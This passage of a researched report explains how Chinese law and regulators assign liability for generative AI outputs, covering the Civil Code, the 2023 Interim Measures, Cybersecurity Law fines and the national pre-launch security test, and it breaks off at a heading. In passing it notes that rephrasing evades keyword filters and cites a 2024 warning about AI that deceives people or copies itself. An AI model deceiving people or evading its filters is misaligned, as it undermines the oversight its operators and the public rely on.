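# The duties Chinese courts and regulators impose on generative AI providers for their outputs

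## How China regulates AI services and decides disputes about them

Generative AI services are chatbots, image generators and similar systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. A company that offers one to the public in China is accountable for its outputs to government agencies, which supervise the company under administrative rules, and to people harmed by those outputs, who can sue it in the civil courts. Rules specific to these services have been in force since August 2023. China had no AI statute when the first disputes reached the courts, so judges have relied mostly on the Civil Code, the general law of contracts, property and civil wrongs that took effect in 2021.

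The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content in general, is the lead supervisor. With six other agencies, it issued the main set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. An agency can act even if there is no victim. It can require checks before a launch, order a company to correct a problem, suspend the service, or, where a statute allows, impose a fine payable to the state. Other agencies are also becoming involved. On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI. The twelve proposed measures include a mechanism for controlling the risks of AI companies' outputs, according to Xinhua's Gao Kang 高亢 (2026) in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*.

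In a civil claim, the injured person has to show that the output infringed a protected right, such as copyright or reputation, and can ask the court to make the company stop, apologise or pay compensation. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, paying a fine does not release the company from civil liability. If an image generator produces a fake advertisement with an actor's face, for example, the CAC can discipline the company and the actor can sue it, and neither has to wait for the other.

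### The ranks of rules, and which of them bind a judge

The rank of a Chinese rule determines how a judge may use it. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* sorts rules into four levels, from highest to lowest: the Constitution; laws; administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government's cabinet) and judicial interpretations of the Supreme People's Court; and local regulations and the rules of individual ministries. Higher bodies enforce this ranking through a procedure that NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) translates as "recording and review".

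| Type of rule | Who makes it | Example | Use in a civil judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Civil Code | Legal basis |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulations | Legal basis where it applies |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Provisions on online harm to personality rights | Legal basis |
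| Departmental rule | CAC and other agencies | Interim Measures | Support for the reasoning only |
| National standard | National standards authority | Security standard for generative AI | At most, evidence of what care was reasonable |
| Judicial policy document | Supreme People's Court | 2026 Opinions on AI disputes | Guidance for judges, no legal basis |

Chinese law limits what lower-ranking rules can do. Under Article 11 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only a law may govern crimes and their punishment or the "basic civil system". Article 91 bars ministries from adding to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council act. The CAC therefore cannot create a new ground for damages, and its power to punish must come from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law.

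National standards are technical documents outside the hierarchy of laws and regulations. Companies must comply with mandatory standards, whose numbers begin with GB, but may choose whether to follow recommended ones (GB/T). The security standard for generative AI is a recommended one, but regulators can still use it to assess whether a service may launch.

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on citation, which the civil-law scholar Wang Jun 汪君 analyzes in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, a civil judgment cannot rest on a departmental rule. The judge may use one in the reasoning after checking that it is valid and lawful, but must tie it to a provision that can serve as the judgment's legal basis. In Wang's example, a student intern was hurt while working overtime at a Shanghai company, although an education ministry notice forbade overtime for interns.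 The court held that the notice was unsuitable as a direct legal basis but could help it judge whether the school had been at fault, which was the test under the tort statute then in force.

A court can use the Interim Measures in a damages claim against a chatbot company in the same way that the notice was used in the claim against the school. The link between breaking a rule and being at fault is weaker here than in medicine. Under Article 1222 of the Civil Code, a hospital that breaks the rules on diagnosis and treatment is presumed to be at fault, but no such presumption exists for AI companies. A breach of the Interim Measures gives a judge a reason to find fault, perhaps a strong one, but the judge must still decide whether the company was at fault. No provision makes compliance a complete defence.

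The Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretations bind lower courts. Its policy documents are what Blackstone Today's *the soft law of supreme peoples court* (2020) calls soft law, meaning norms that affect how people behave without having the status of formal law. The court's rules reserve a few titles for judicial interpretations, and "opinions" is not one of them. The 2026 Opinions are therefore guidance on how the court wants judges to read the Civil Code, which remains the law they apply.

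### The internet courts and the weight of a ruling

China has courts that specialise in online disputes in Hangzhou, since 2017, and in Beijing and Guangzhou, since 2018. Parties file, argue and receive judgment mostly online. These are trial courts at the lowest level of the ordinary hierarchy. Each has jurisdiction over its own city, and the losing side can appeal to a higher court there. They have issued several of the best-known AI rulings, and ordinary courts in cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing have issued others.

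China has no formal doctrine of precedent, so a ruling by any of these courts binds only the parties to it. It does have a set of officially selected cases, which carry differing weight.

Among past court decisions, guiding cases carry the most weight. The Supreme People's Court selects them, and lower courts are supposed to follow their approach in similar disputes. Under its *Implementing Rules of the Provisions on Case Guidance* (2015), a judge quotes a guiding case in the reasoning but does not cite it as the legal basis, and must respond if a party relies on one. The court also runs a searchable case database, with working rules dating from May 2024. According to China Justice Observer, judges may consider the reasoning of a similar case in the database but may not use the case as the basis of a ruling.

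"Typical cases" rank below these. The Supreme People's Court and lower courts publish them in batches to illustrate a theme. Their standing is unclear, since such collections appear under varying titles and lawyers are still waiting for guidance on how they relate to other sources of law, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on the court's work. Courts also promote their own rulings as examples. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) describes a ruling by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court against a technology firm that fired a worker after telling him AI could replace him. The court said the judgment should be seen as an "exemplary case" that could guide later ones.

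Typical cases still matter, because a trial judge facing an unfamiliar question about a chatbot has few other sources to consult, and a published case shows what a higher court is likely to uphold on appeal. But another court can reach a different result on similar facts without breaking any rule, so one Guangzhou judgment does not settle the law for all of China.

### Developers, providers, users and platforms

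Responsibility for an output depends first on the role each company or person played in producing it. The developer trains or builds the model. The provider offers a service to the public, using its own model or someone else's. Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services. The definition expressly includes services delivered through a programming interface, which lets one company's software call another company's model. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that builds a model and keeps it in-house.

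Article 22 also defines a user, as a person or organisation that uses the service to generate content. A platform hosts or passes on material that other people supply, as a video site or social network does. The Civil Code's term for a platform is "network service provider", which is easy to confuse with the provider of an AI service.

One company can hold several of these roles. Suppose one firm trains an image model and sells access to it, and a second firm uses that access to build a drawing app. The first firm is a developer, and it is also a provider if it sells access to the public. The second firm is a provider, though it has not developed a model.

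Courts have difficulty treating a generative service as a platform because it helps produce the content. A video site hosts films that other people made, but an image generator turns a customer's sentence into a picture, so one can plausibly argue that either the customer or the provider made it. If the provider made it, the provider may have infringed directly, whereas if the customer did, the provider is at most liable for contributory infringement, which means helping with or failing to stop another person's infringement.

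### Four provisions of the Civil Code

Article 1165 sets out the general rule of fault liability. Anyone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights and causes harm is liable, and fault includes intent and negligence. For example, a chatbot company would be at fault if it knew its service invented criminal records for real people, did nothing, and one of them lost a job as a result. The claimant normally has to prove fault. In AI cases, most of the argument is about the provider's duty of care, meaning what a careful provider would have done.

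The notice rule, or safe harbour, is in Article 1195. A rights holder sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. The platform must promptly forward the notice to the user concerned and take the measures necessary given the evidence and the type of service, such as deleting or blocking the material. If an artist reports a stolen drawing and the site leaves it up for another month, the site shares liability for the additional harm caused by the delay. The rule protects platforms because it does not make them liable for harm done before the notice.

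Under Article 1197, the red-flag rule, a platform that knew or should have known that a user was infringing and took no necessary measures is liable jointly with the user, even if it received no notice. For example, a site whose editors put an obviously pirated cartoon on the front page cannot defend itself by saying that nobody complained. The Supreme People's Court has partly clarified "should have known" in its judicial interpretation on online harm to personality rights (the rights in one's name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy). Judges consider whether the platform recommended or edited the material, how obvious the infringement was, and what preventive steps were technically possible. All of these factors also apply to AI services, especially the last one.

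Article 1202 makes producers strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products. A phone maker whose battery burns a customer is liable even if its factory took every reasonable precaution. Under Article 1203, the victim may also claim from the seller. The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but does not have to show that the company trained or tested the product carelessly. This would be a large advantage for a person injured by a chatbot's answer, because the company holds the evidence of carelessness. The obvious objection is that a chatbot's answer may not be a "product" at all.

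### The state of general AI legislation

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November, stated that China did not yet have a unified national AI law. The closest provision in force is Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Cowhig's *2026: Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) translates it as saying that the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The translated paragraph states policy and does not impose a duty on providers for any particular output.

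In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work toward a draft of a fuller AI law (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). In the preface to its 2026 legislative plan, published on 11 May, it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The plan lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and 24 administrative regulations to write or revise, but none of them is an AI law (*China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, translated by China IP Law Update, 2026). Two other entries could affect providers sooner. The CAC and two ministries are to revise the basic regulation on internet information services, and a reserve list includes an amendment to the Product Quality Law, which defines what a product is.

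The legislature has no firm timetable for AI legislation either. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its annual legislative plan as amended in April, lists AI among the preparatory projects, which the bodies concerned are to research and draft, with review as circumstances allow. AI legislation is not among the 15 bills up for continued review or the 19 up for a first reading.

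Chinese officials have sounded more definite about an AI law during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of speeding up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). By 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised to speed up the legislative process for a law it named the "AI Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications. Caixin's account of the speech contains no date for a draft.

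Even a finished draft would take time to become law. Under the Legislation Law, the Standing Committee generally considers a bill at three meetings before voting, or at two if there is broad agreement, and the public normally gets at least 30 days to comment. Unless the leadership speeds up the process, the Civil Code and the CAC's rules will govern provider liability well into 2027.

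## The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took comments until 10 May. According to the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC approved the final version at an internal meeting on 23 May and issued it on 10 July, to take effect on 15 August. The final version has 24 articles. AGORA, a database of AI rules, reproduces China Law Translate's full English translation in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

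### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank therefore has no duties under the Measures when its staff draft letters with a chatbot, but it does when it offers the chatbot to customers on its website. The Civil Code still applies if one of the staff letters defames somebody. The Measures do not define "the public", so it is less clear how they affect a service sold only to other businesses. Providers must also follow any separate state rules on using these services for news, film and television or artistic creation.

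The exemption relaxed the April draft. In DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), that draft covered the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public, although the Chinese can also be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service. Duan Zhichao 段志超, Cai Kemeng 蔡克蒙 and Jin Jin 金今 (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that the change greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured those that wanted to use AI internally.

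The Measures apply even to a company that relies on someone else's model. One of ten enforcement cases that the CAC released in September 2026, reprinted in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), concerned a Jiangsu company whose two websites passed users' questions to several large models. The company had not carried out a security assessment. The local CAC office gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, warned companies not to assume that compliance is the model maker's responsibility, but added that not every product that calls a model necessarily needs its own assessment.

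Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad to users in China breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. The obvious technical measure is to block access, and OpenAI itself already blocks mainland users. Regulators can more easily reach people inside China who resell access. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024.

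### What a provider owes for its outputs

Article 16 divides supervision among eight kinds of department, from internet information to press and publication, each within its own field. The CAC's local offices handle most of the published cases. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

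| Article | Duty | Preventive or reactive | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Generate no prohibited content; respect other people's rights | Preventive | CAC offices; police for offences; courts, if an injured person sues |
| 9 | Take responsibility as a producer of online content | Both | CAC offices |
| 10 | State intended users and uses; protect minors from overreliance | Preventive | CAC offices |
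| 12 | Label generated images, video and similar content | Preventive | CAC offices |
| 14 | Stop, remove, correct and report illegal content | Reactive | CAC offices; police for offences by users |
| 15 | Run a complaint channel | Set up in advance, used afterwards | CAC offices, including on a user's complaint |
| 17 | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Preventive | The national CAC and its local offices |
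| 21 | Penalties for any of the above | Reactive | Each agency in its own field |

Article 4 binds both providers and users, and parts of it are flat prohibitions. A service must not generate content that laws or administrative regulations ban, including content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It also must not infringe anyone's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information, or endanger their physical or mental health. The article requires only "effective measures" on discrimination, transparency and accuracy, so a provider can comply with the accuracy rule and still produce wrong answers. The rule on prohibited content is stricter, and a provider breaks it if one banned slogan gets through, even if its filters are excellent.

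Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a term from earlier rules governing online content. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's (2024) summary of those rules, a producer must not make, copy or publish illegal material, and must take steps against undesirable material such as vulgar content or incitement to regional discrimination. A platform must moderate content, including through account management, review of posts, real-time patrols and emergency response. Zhong Lun concluded that a service like ChatGPT is both a producer and a platform, and owes both sets of duties.

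Under Article 10, the provider must disclose the service's intended users and uses, guide users towards lawful use, and take effective measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on it. Article 12 requires the provider to label generated content, in formats that the 2025 Labelling Measures now prescribe.

When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the fault by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Suppose a chatbot tells several users that a named doctor has a conviction for fraud. The article requires correction as well as removal because the model composes each answer afresh, so deleting those conversations would leave it just as likely to repeat the claim. A filter that blocks the claim would be quicker than retraining, and the words "such as"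 appear to allow it. If the provider finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter.

The article sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and does not define discovery, but a well-founded complaint would presumably count. Article 15 requires providers to set up a complaint channel that is easy to find, publish its procedure and the response times they have chosen, and tell complainants the outcome. The channel must be open to the public, so an actor whose face appears in a stranger's generated video can use it without being a customer. Users can also complain directly to the authorities under Article 18.

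Article 17 covers only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could sway opinion or get people to act together. Many services fall into this group, and 1,245 had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### From the April draft to the July text

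The April draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". No provider could have complied, because a language model produces text that is probable given its training and the user's request, without checking each sentence against the facts, and will sometimes state falsehoods. Read literally, the rule would also have banned fiction. The final Article 4 instead requires providers to take effective measures, based on the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. This lets a regulator expect more from a medical advice service than from a story generator. In a smaller change, the final version narrows the draft's ban on "false information" to information that is both false and harmful, so a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle probably no longer breaches the rule.

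The draft also required providers to filter any content they found, or users reported, that did not conform to the Measures, and to prevent its recurrence within three months through further training or similar methods. Such training changes a model's behaviour on many subjects at once and cannot guarantee that a particular statement never returns. A popular service would have faced many of these deadlines at the same time. The final Article 14 has no three-month limit and covers only illegal content, leaving out output that merely falls short of some other requirement.

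The regulators relaxed several other provisions:

- The draft required a security assessment before any public launch, whatever the service's influence on opinion.
- Providers would have had to guard all users against overreliance, where the final text mentions only minors.
- They would have had to ensure that training data was accurate and objective. They now have to take effective measures to improve it.
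- A duty to collect users' real identities gave way to a duty to sign a service agreement with them, although the Cybersecurity Law still requires real identities for services such as instant messaging.

The final text is stricter than the draft in some places. The draft required providers to suspend users who broke the law, but not to report them. The final text requires providers to report illegal content and users' illegal activities to the authorities. It also adds harm to the national interest and the nation's image to the list of prohibited content, and includes a new article on foreign services. However, it drops a protection for people injured by an output. Under the draft, a provider that learned its system was infringing someone's likeness, reputation, privacy or trade secrets had to stop generating the material. Under the final text, the injured person has to argue that the output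 is "illegal content" under Article 14.

Most commentators saw the revision as a shift in industry's favour. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes an abrupt change from a draft strongly oriented towards control to a text more considerate of innovation. Cai Peng's (2023) article-by-article comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, found the final duties more restrained. The government's published answers to journalists, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, called for "tolerant and prudent" supervision and quoted Xi Jinping's instruction to a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks.

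The changes only partly support this. Regulators relaxed demands that engineers could not meet or that would have slowed the development of models. They conceded little on political content. They dropped a vague ban on material that might upset economic or social order, but they lengthened the rest of the list of banned content and added the reporting duty. They seem to have wanted a domestic industry that could keep up with foreign rivals while they kept their control over what the Chinese public reads.

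### Penalties and the amended Cybersecurity Law

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 requires regulators to apply the penalties in four statutes, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and in other laws and administrative regulations. If none of these provides a penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a set date. If the provider refuses to make the correction, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Public-order offences and crimes are handled under their own procedures.

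The April draft would have added a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 and a power to terminate the service. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, took the removal of both as a sign that regulators preferred to guide companies into compliance first. The regulators lost little by the removal, because they can still impose far larger fines under the statutes.

For outputs, the statute that matters most is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025. Its Article 69 applies to network operators, a term that includes anyone providing a service over a network. In the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an operator that fails to stop, delete, record or report prohibited information faces these fines:

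| Situation | Fine for the company (RMB) | Fine for the individuals responsible (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | 50,000 to 500,000, at the regulator's discretion | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

In the middle tier the regulator may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke its licences, and in the top tier it must impose a measure of this kind. A large technology company could easily pay ten million yuan (about US$1.4 million), but losing the right to operate would hurt it much more.

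The amendment also raised the fines for failing to protect a network against attacks and leaks. The maximum for an ordinary operator rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million where the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) attributes the increase partly to a wish to match the data security and personal information laws. A chatbot company could incur these fines if its users' conversations leaked, but probably not for what the chatbot wrote.

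The content fines do not fit generative AI perfectly either. Article 49, which sets out the duty to stop and delete, begins with information "published by their users", but a user who privately asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer has not published anything. Article 52 closes part of this gap by allowing an authority that finds prohibited information to order a network operator to stop transmitting it, whoever produced it. An operator that ignores the order faces the same fines. Article 51 requires a complaint channel, but the law attaches no specific fine to that article, so a provider with a broken channel would more likely face the warnings and correction orders in the Interim Measures.

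Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) highlighted the amendment's other new element, the policy statement on AI in Article 20. No penalty clause refers to the statement, so a regulator cannot fine a provider for breaching it. Jin Xin's 金歆 *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) quoted Zhao Peng, a law professor, who said the statement reflected a position that takes development and security together. Article 3 of the Interim Measures uses the same formula.

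In the published AI cases, regulators have mostly imposed penalties at the low end of the scale. In December 2025 the Chongqing authorities penalised a platform that had no proper moderation system and whose chat function had generated prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). They cited both the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, which suggests that they did not see the reference to users' publications as an obstacle. They issued a correction order and a formal warning. In April 2026 the CAC found labelling failures at three better-known apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists regulatory interviews, correction orders, warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible.

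In the ten cases of September 2026, regulators fined six organisations, mostly over hacked websites, stolen data or misuse of personal information, but neither of the two AI companies. One of the two was the Jiangsu reseller. The other, a Sichuan company, had offered AI chat and image generation without labels or a security assessment. The regulator ordered its mini-program (an app that runs inside WeChat) offline, which can be worse than a fine for a small company.

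The numbers from a national campaign against AI misuse are much larger. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The targets ranged from accounts impersonating public figures to sexually explicit chatbot characters, so the total is a poor measure of how often regulators act over a model's own output. However, the CAC said that the providers of Doubao, Qwen and other leading chatbots had tightened their review of outputs during the campaign.

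### Article 9 and the provider as author

One objection to Article 9 is that the word "producer" makes the provider the author of everything its model writes. A newspaper is responsible for an article because it chose to print it. If a chatbot company is in the same position, every unlawful sentence is the company's own wrongful act, even if nobody there knew of it, and the company cannot rely on the notice rule, which protects those who host other people's material. In a related criticism, Xiong Qi 熊琦 (2025) argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that China's governance documents in general do not clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service, which leaves it unclear what kind of actor an AI platform is and on what ground it should be liable.

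The drafting history weakens the objection. The April draft made the provider the producer "of the content generated by the product", which comes close to authorship. The final text drops that phrase and makes the provider responsible "in accordance with law" as a producer of online information content, an existing category of regulated company. Other provisions are also hard to reconcile with the provider being the sole author. Article 14 sets out what providers must do when they discover illegal content or users breaking the law with the service. Article 9 itself requires an agreement that divides rights and obligations between provider and user.

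In a civil claim, the legal rank of the Measures matters more than their wording, because a court has to base the provider's liability on the Civil Code, which generally requires fault. Most scholars accept this approach but reach different conclusions. Xiong would still classify AI platforms as network service providers and apply the notice rule to them by analogy. Yang Xianbin 杨显滨 (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, accepts that the provider is both content producer and platform manager, but concludes that its liability should in principle be indirect and supplementary, becoming joint liability if it knew or should have known of the infringement. Xu Wei 徐伟 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, considers the provider's fault when it generates the content to be negligence, and argues for modest damages because an answer in a private conversation usually reaches few people.

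A provider has a weaker defense against a regulator. The CAC does not need to prove fault under the Civil Code, and the ban on generating prohibited content has no exception for unforeseen output. The authorities in the Chongqing case cited missing safeguards as well as the prohibited material, which suggests that they consider whether a company took precautions, although the Measures do not require them to.

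## Filtering and testing before a service may launch

Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans certain content but does not set a test for whether a model is safe enough to release. Engineers use a national standard for that, GB/T 45654-2025, which lists risks, sample sizes and pass rates. The standards authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for services that could sway public opinion, which must pass a security assessment under Article 17. The standard is only recommended, but a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to complete its filing.

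The drafters included China's national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so some of the largest providers helped write the test their own models have to pass.

### The 2024 forerunner

Most of the figures come from TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued on 29 February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the introduction to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET observed that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar internationally,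 while the guidelines on questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to China's censored internet.

The 2025 standard kept the pass rates but changed several other requirements:

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services built on another company's model | Must use a model filed with the authorities | No such rule |
| Users who enter banned material | Suspension or similar after three such inputs in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes its own limit |
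| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Test questions | No rule on languages or media | Must cover every language and medium the service offers |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No rule | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a user's device | No rule | Separate requirements |
| Supply of chips and software | Provider must assess its security | No rule |
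| Long-term risks | Warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself, and about malware and weapons | No such warning |

The first of these changes matters less than it appears to, because only services that use a filed model can use the simplified registration procedure. The warning about long-term risks had no test attached, so removing it did not make the assessment easier.

The standard also moved most of the figures from the main text to an appendix of reference methods, which seems to leave a provider free to justify a different method. Of the main thresholds, only the 5% limit on bad material in a data source and the 90% pass rate for outputs remain in the main text. In a note to its translation of the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), CSET doubted that the stricter measures were enforceable when Chinese companies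 compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### Thirty-one risks

The standard divides the risks into five groups. The first closely follows the list of prohibited content in Article 4. For each group, the appendix sets a minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions per risk.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
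| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, including copyright infringement | 5 | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as reputation and privacy | 7 | None | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | None | 20 | None |
| **Minimum for the whole collection** | **31** | **10,000** | **2,000** | **500** |

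The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 general test questions, and the provider decides how to make up the rest of the required totals. The minimums emphasize political content. A provider needs at least 1,600 keywords for the first group of risks but none for copyright, although a Guangzhou court has required keyword blocking in a copyright case about an image generator.

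The checks start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the provider must examine a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. It must check the data again after collecting it. A source can be a single website or an open-source dataset, so the way a provider divides its data affects the result. A forum with 8% such material would fail on its own but could pass as part of a large dataset that averages 3%.

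The provider must then filter all the data. Afterwards, staff check at least 4,000 random items of each type, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of each type. The threshold for this check is higher, at 98%, perhaps because software misses problems a person would notice.

A provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. According to CSET, the Chinese word for "foreign" here also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A provider that uses Chinese-language text from outside the mainland's censorship system must therefore combine it with mainland text.

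### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. It therefore cannot refuse every question about politics, even though doing so could avoid most prohibited content.

To test this, the provider writes two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions about the 17 political and discrimination risks, which the model should refuse. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects close to the forbidden ones: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For example, a request for a slogan calling for the overthrow of the socialist system would belong in the first set,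 and a question about how the National People's Congress chooses the president would belong in the second. The provider of a specialised model, such as one for medical advice, may leave subjects the model does not cover out of the second set, but must then add them to the first.

The duty to answer does not protect open discussion, because the answer must still avoid all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. A model that gives a critical account of a historical event might therefore fail where one that gives the official account would pass. This aim was more explicit in the 2024 document, which required providers to screen users' inputs to guide the model towards "positive" content.

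### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a Chinese-language chatbot that produces only text. It draws random samples from its question sets and gets these results:

| Test | Sample | Needed to pass | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check the answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers | 938 | Pass |
| Software checks the answers for the same risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers | 921 | Pass |
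| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 288 | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 24 | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it must pass all four tests and it refused 8% of the questions it should have answered. The engineers retrain it to be less cautious. On the second attempt it wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it fails again because it now refuses just 281 of the 300 it should refuse. Making a model more willing to answer on sensitive subjects tends to affect both results, so the company may need several rounds to pass both tests.

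Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. A model whose answers are clean exactly 90% of the time would pass a 1,000-question check only about half the time, while one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time. A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore has to aim slightly above the standard.

A more serious weakness is that each pass rate averages many risks together. Only 50 questions in a set of 2,000 need to be about separatism, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could give unacceptable answers to all of them and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same weakness. About 12 of its 300 questions would be about separatism, and a model can answer 15 and still pass. The company also writes the questions, and easier ones produce better scores. But it cannot rely on this, because regulators run their own tests and do not publish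 what they ask.

The test questions are all about the listed risks, so a 90% pass rate does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is unlawful. Article 4 has no 10% tolerance, so passing the test does not permit the answers that fail.

### Where the filtering takes place

The 90% threshold applies to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A company therefore cannot pass by putting a keyword filter in front of an unsafe model. It has to make the model safer through training, and the standard suggests fine-tuning it on examples that staff have labelled for safety.

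Providers can also place filters around the model. A keyword filter looks for listed words. It is fast and needs little computing power, but users can get around it by rephrasing, and it blocks harmless uses of the listed words. A classification model is a second AI model that assigns text to categories such as "violence" or "ethnic hatred". It can recognise a rephrased request, but it needs more computing power and its mistakes are harder to predict. The standard mentions both methods, and a provider can use the keyword filter for obvious cases and the classifier for the rest.

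These layers make it hard to measure how much of the political censorship in Chinese models the rules cause. If a chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the subject may have been missing from its training data, the company may have trained it to refuse, or a filter may have caught the question. A researcher can bypass the company's filters by downloading the model, where the company allows this, and running it independently. Any remaining refusals come from the model itself. But a model trained largely on mainland websites would also absorb censorship that predates the company's data collection. Comparing Chinese and American models can show how large the difference is, but not how much of it the filing rules cause. Comparing versions of the same model from before and after its filing would better isolate the rules' effect, but companies rarely have a reason to release the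 earlier version.

### How a provider files a service

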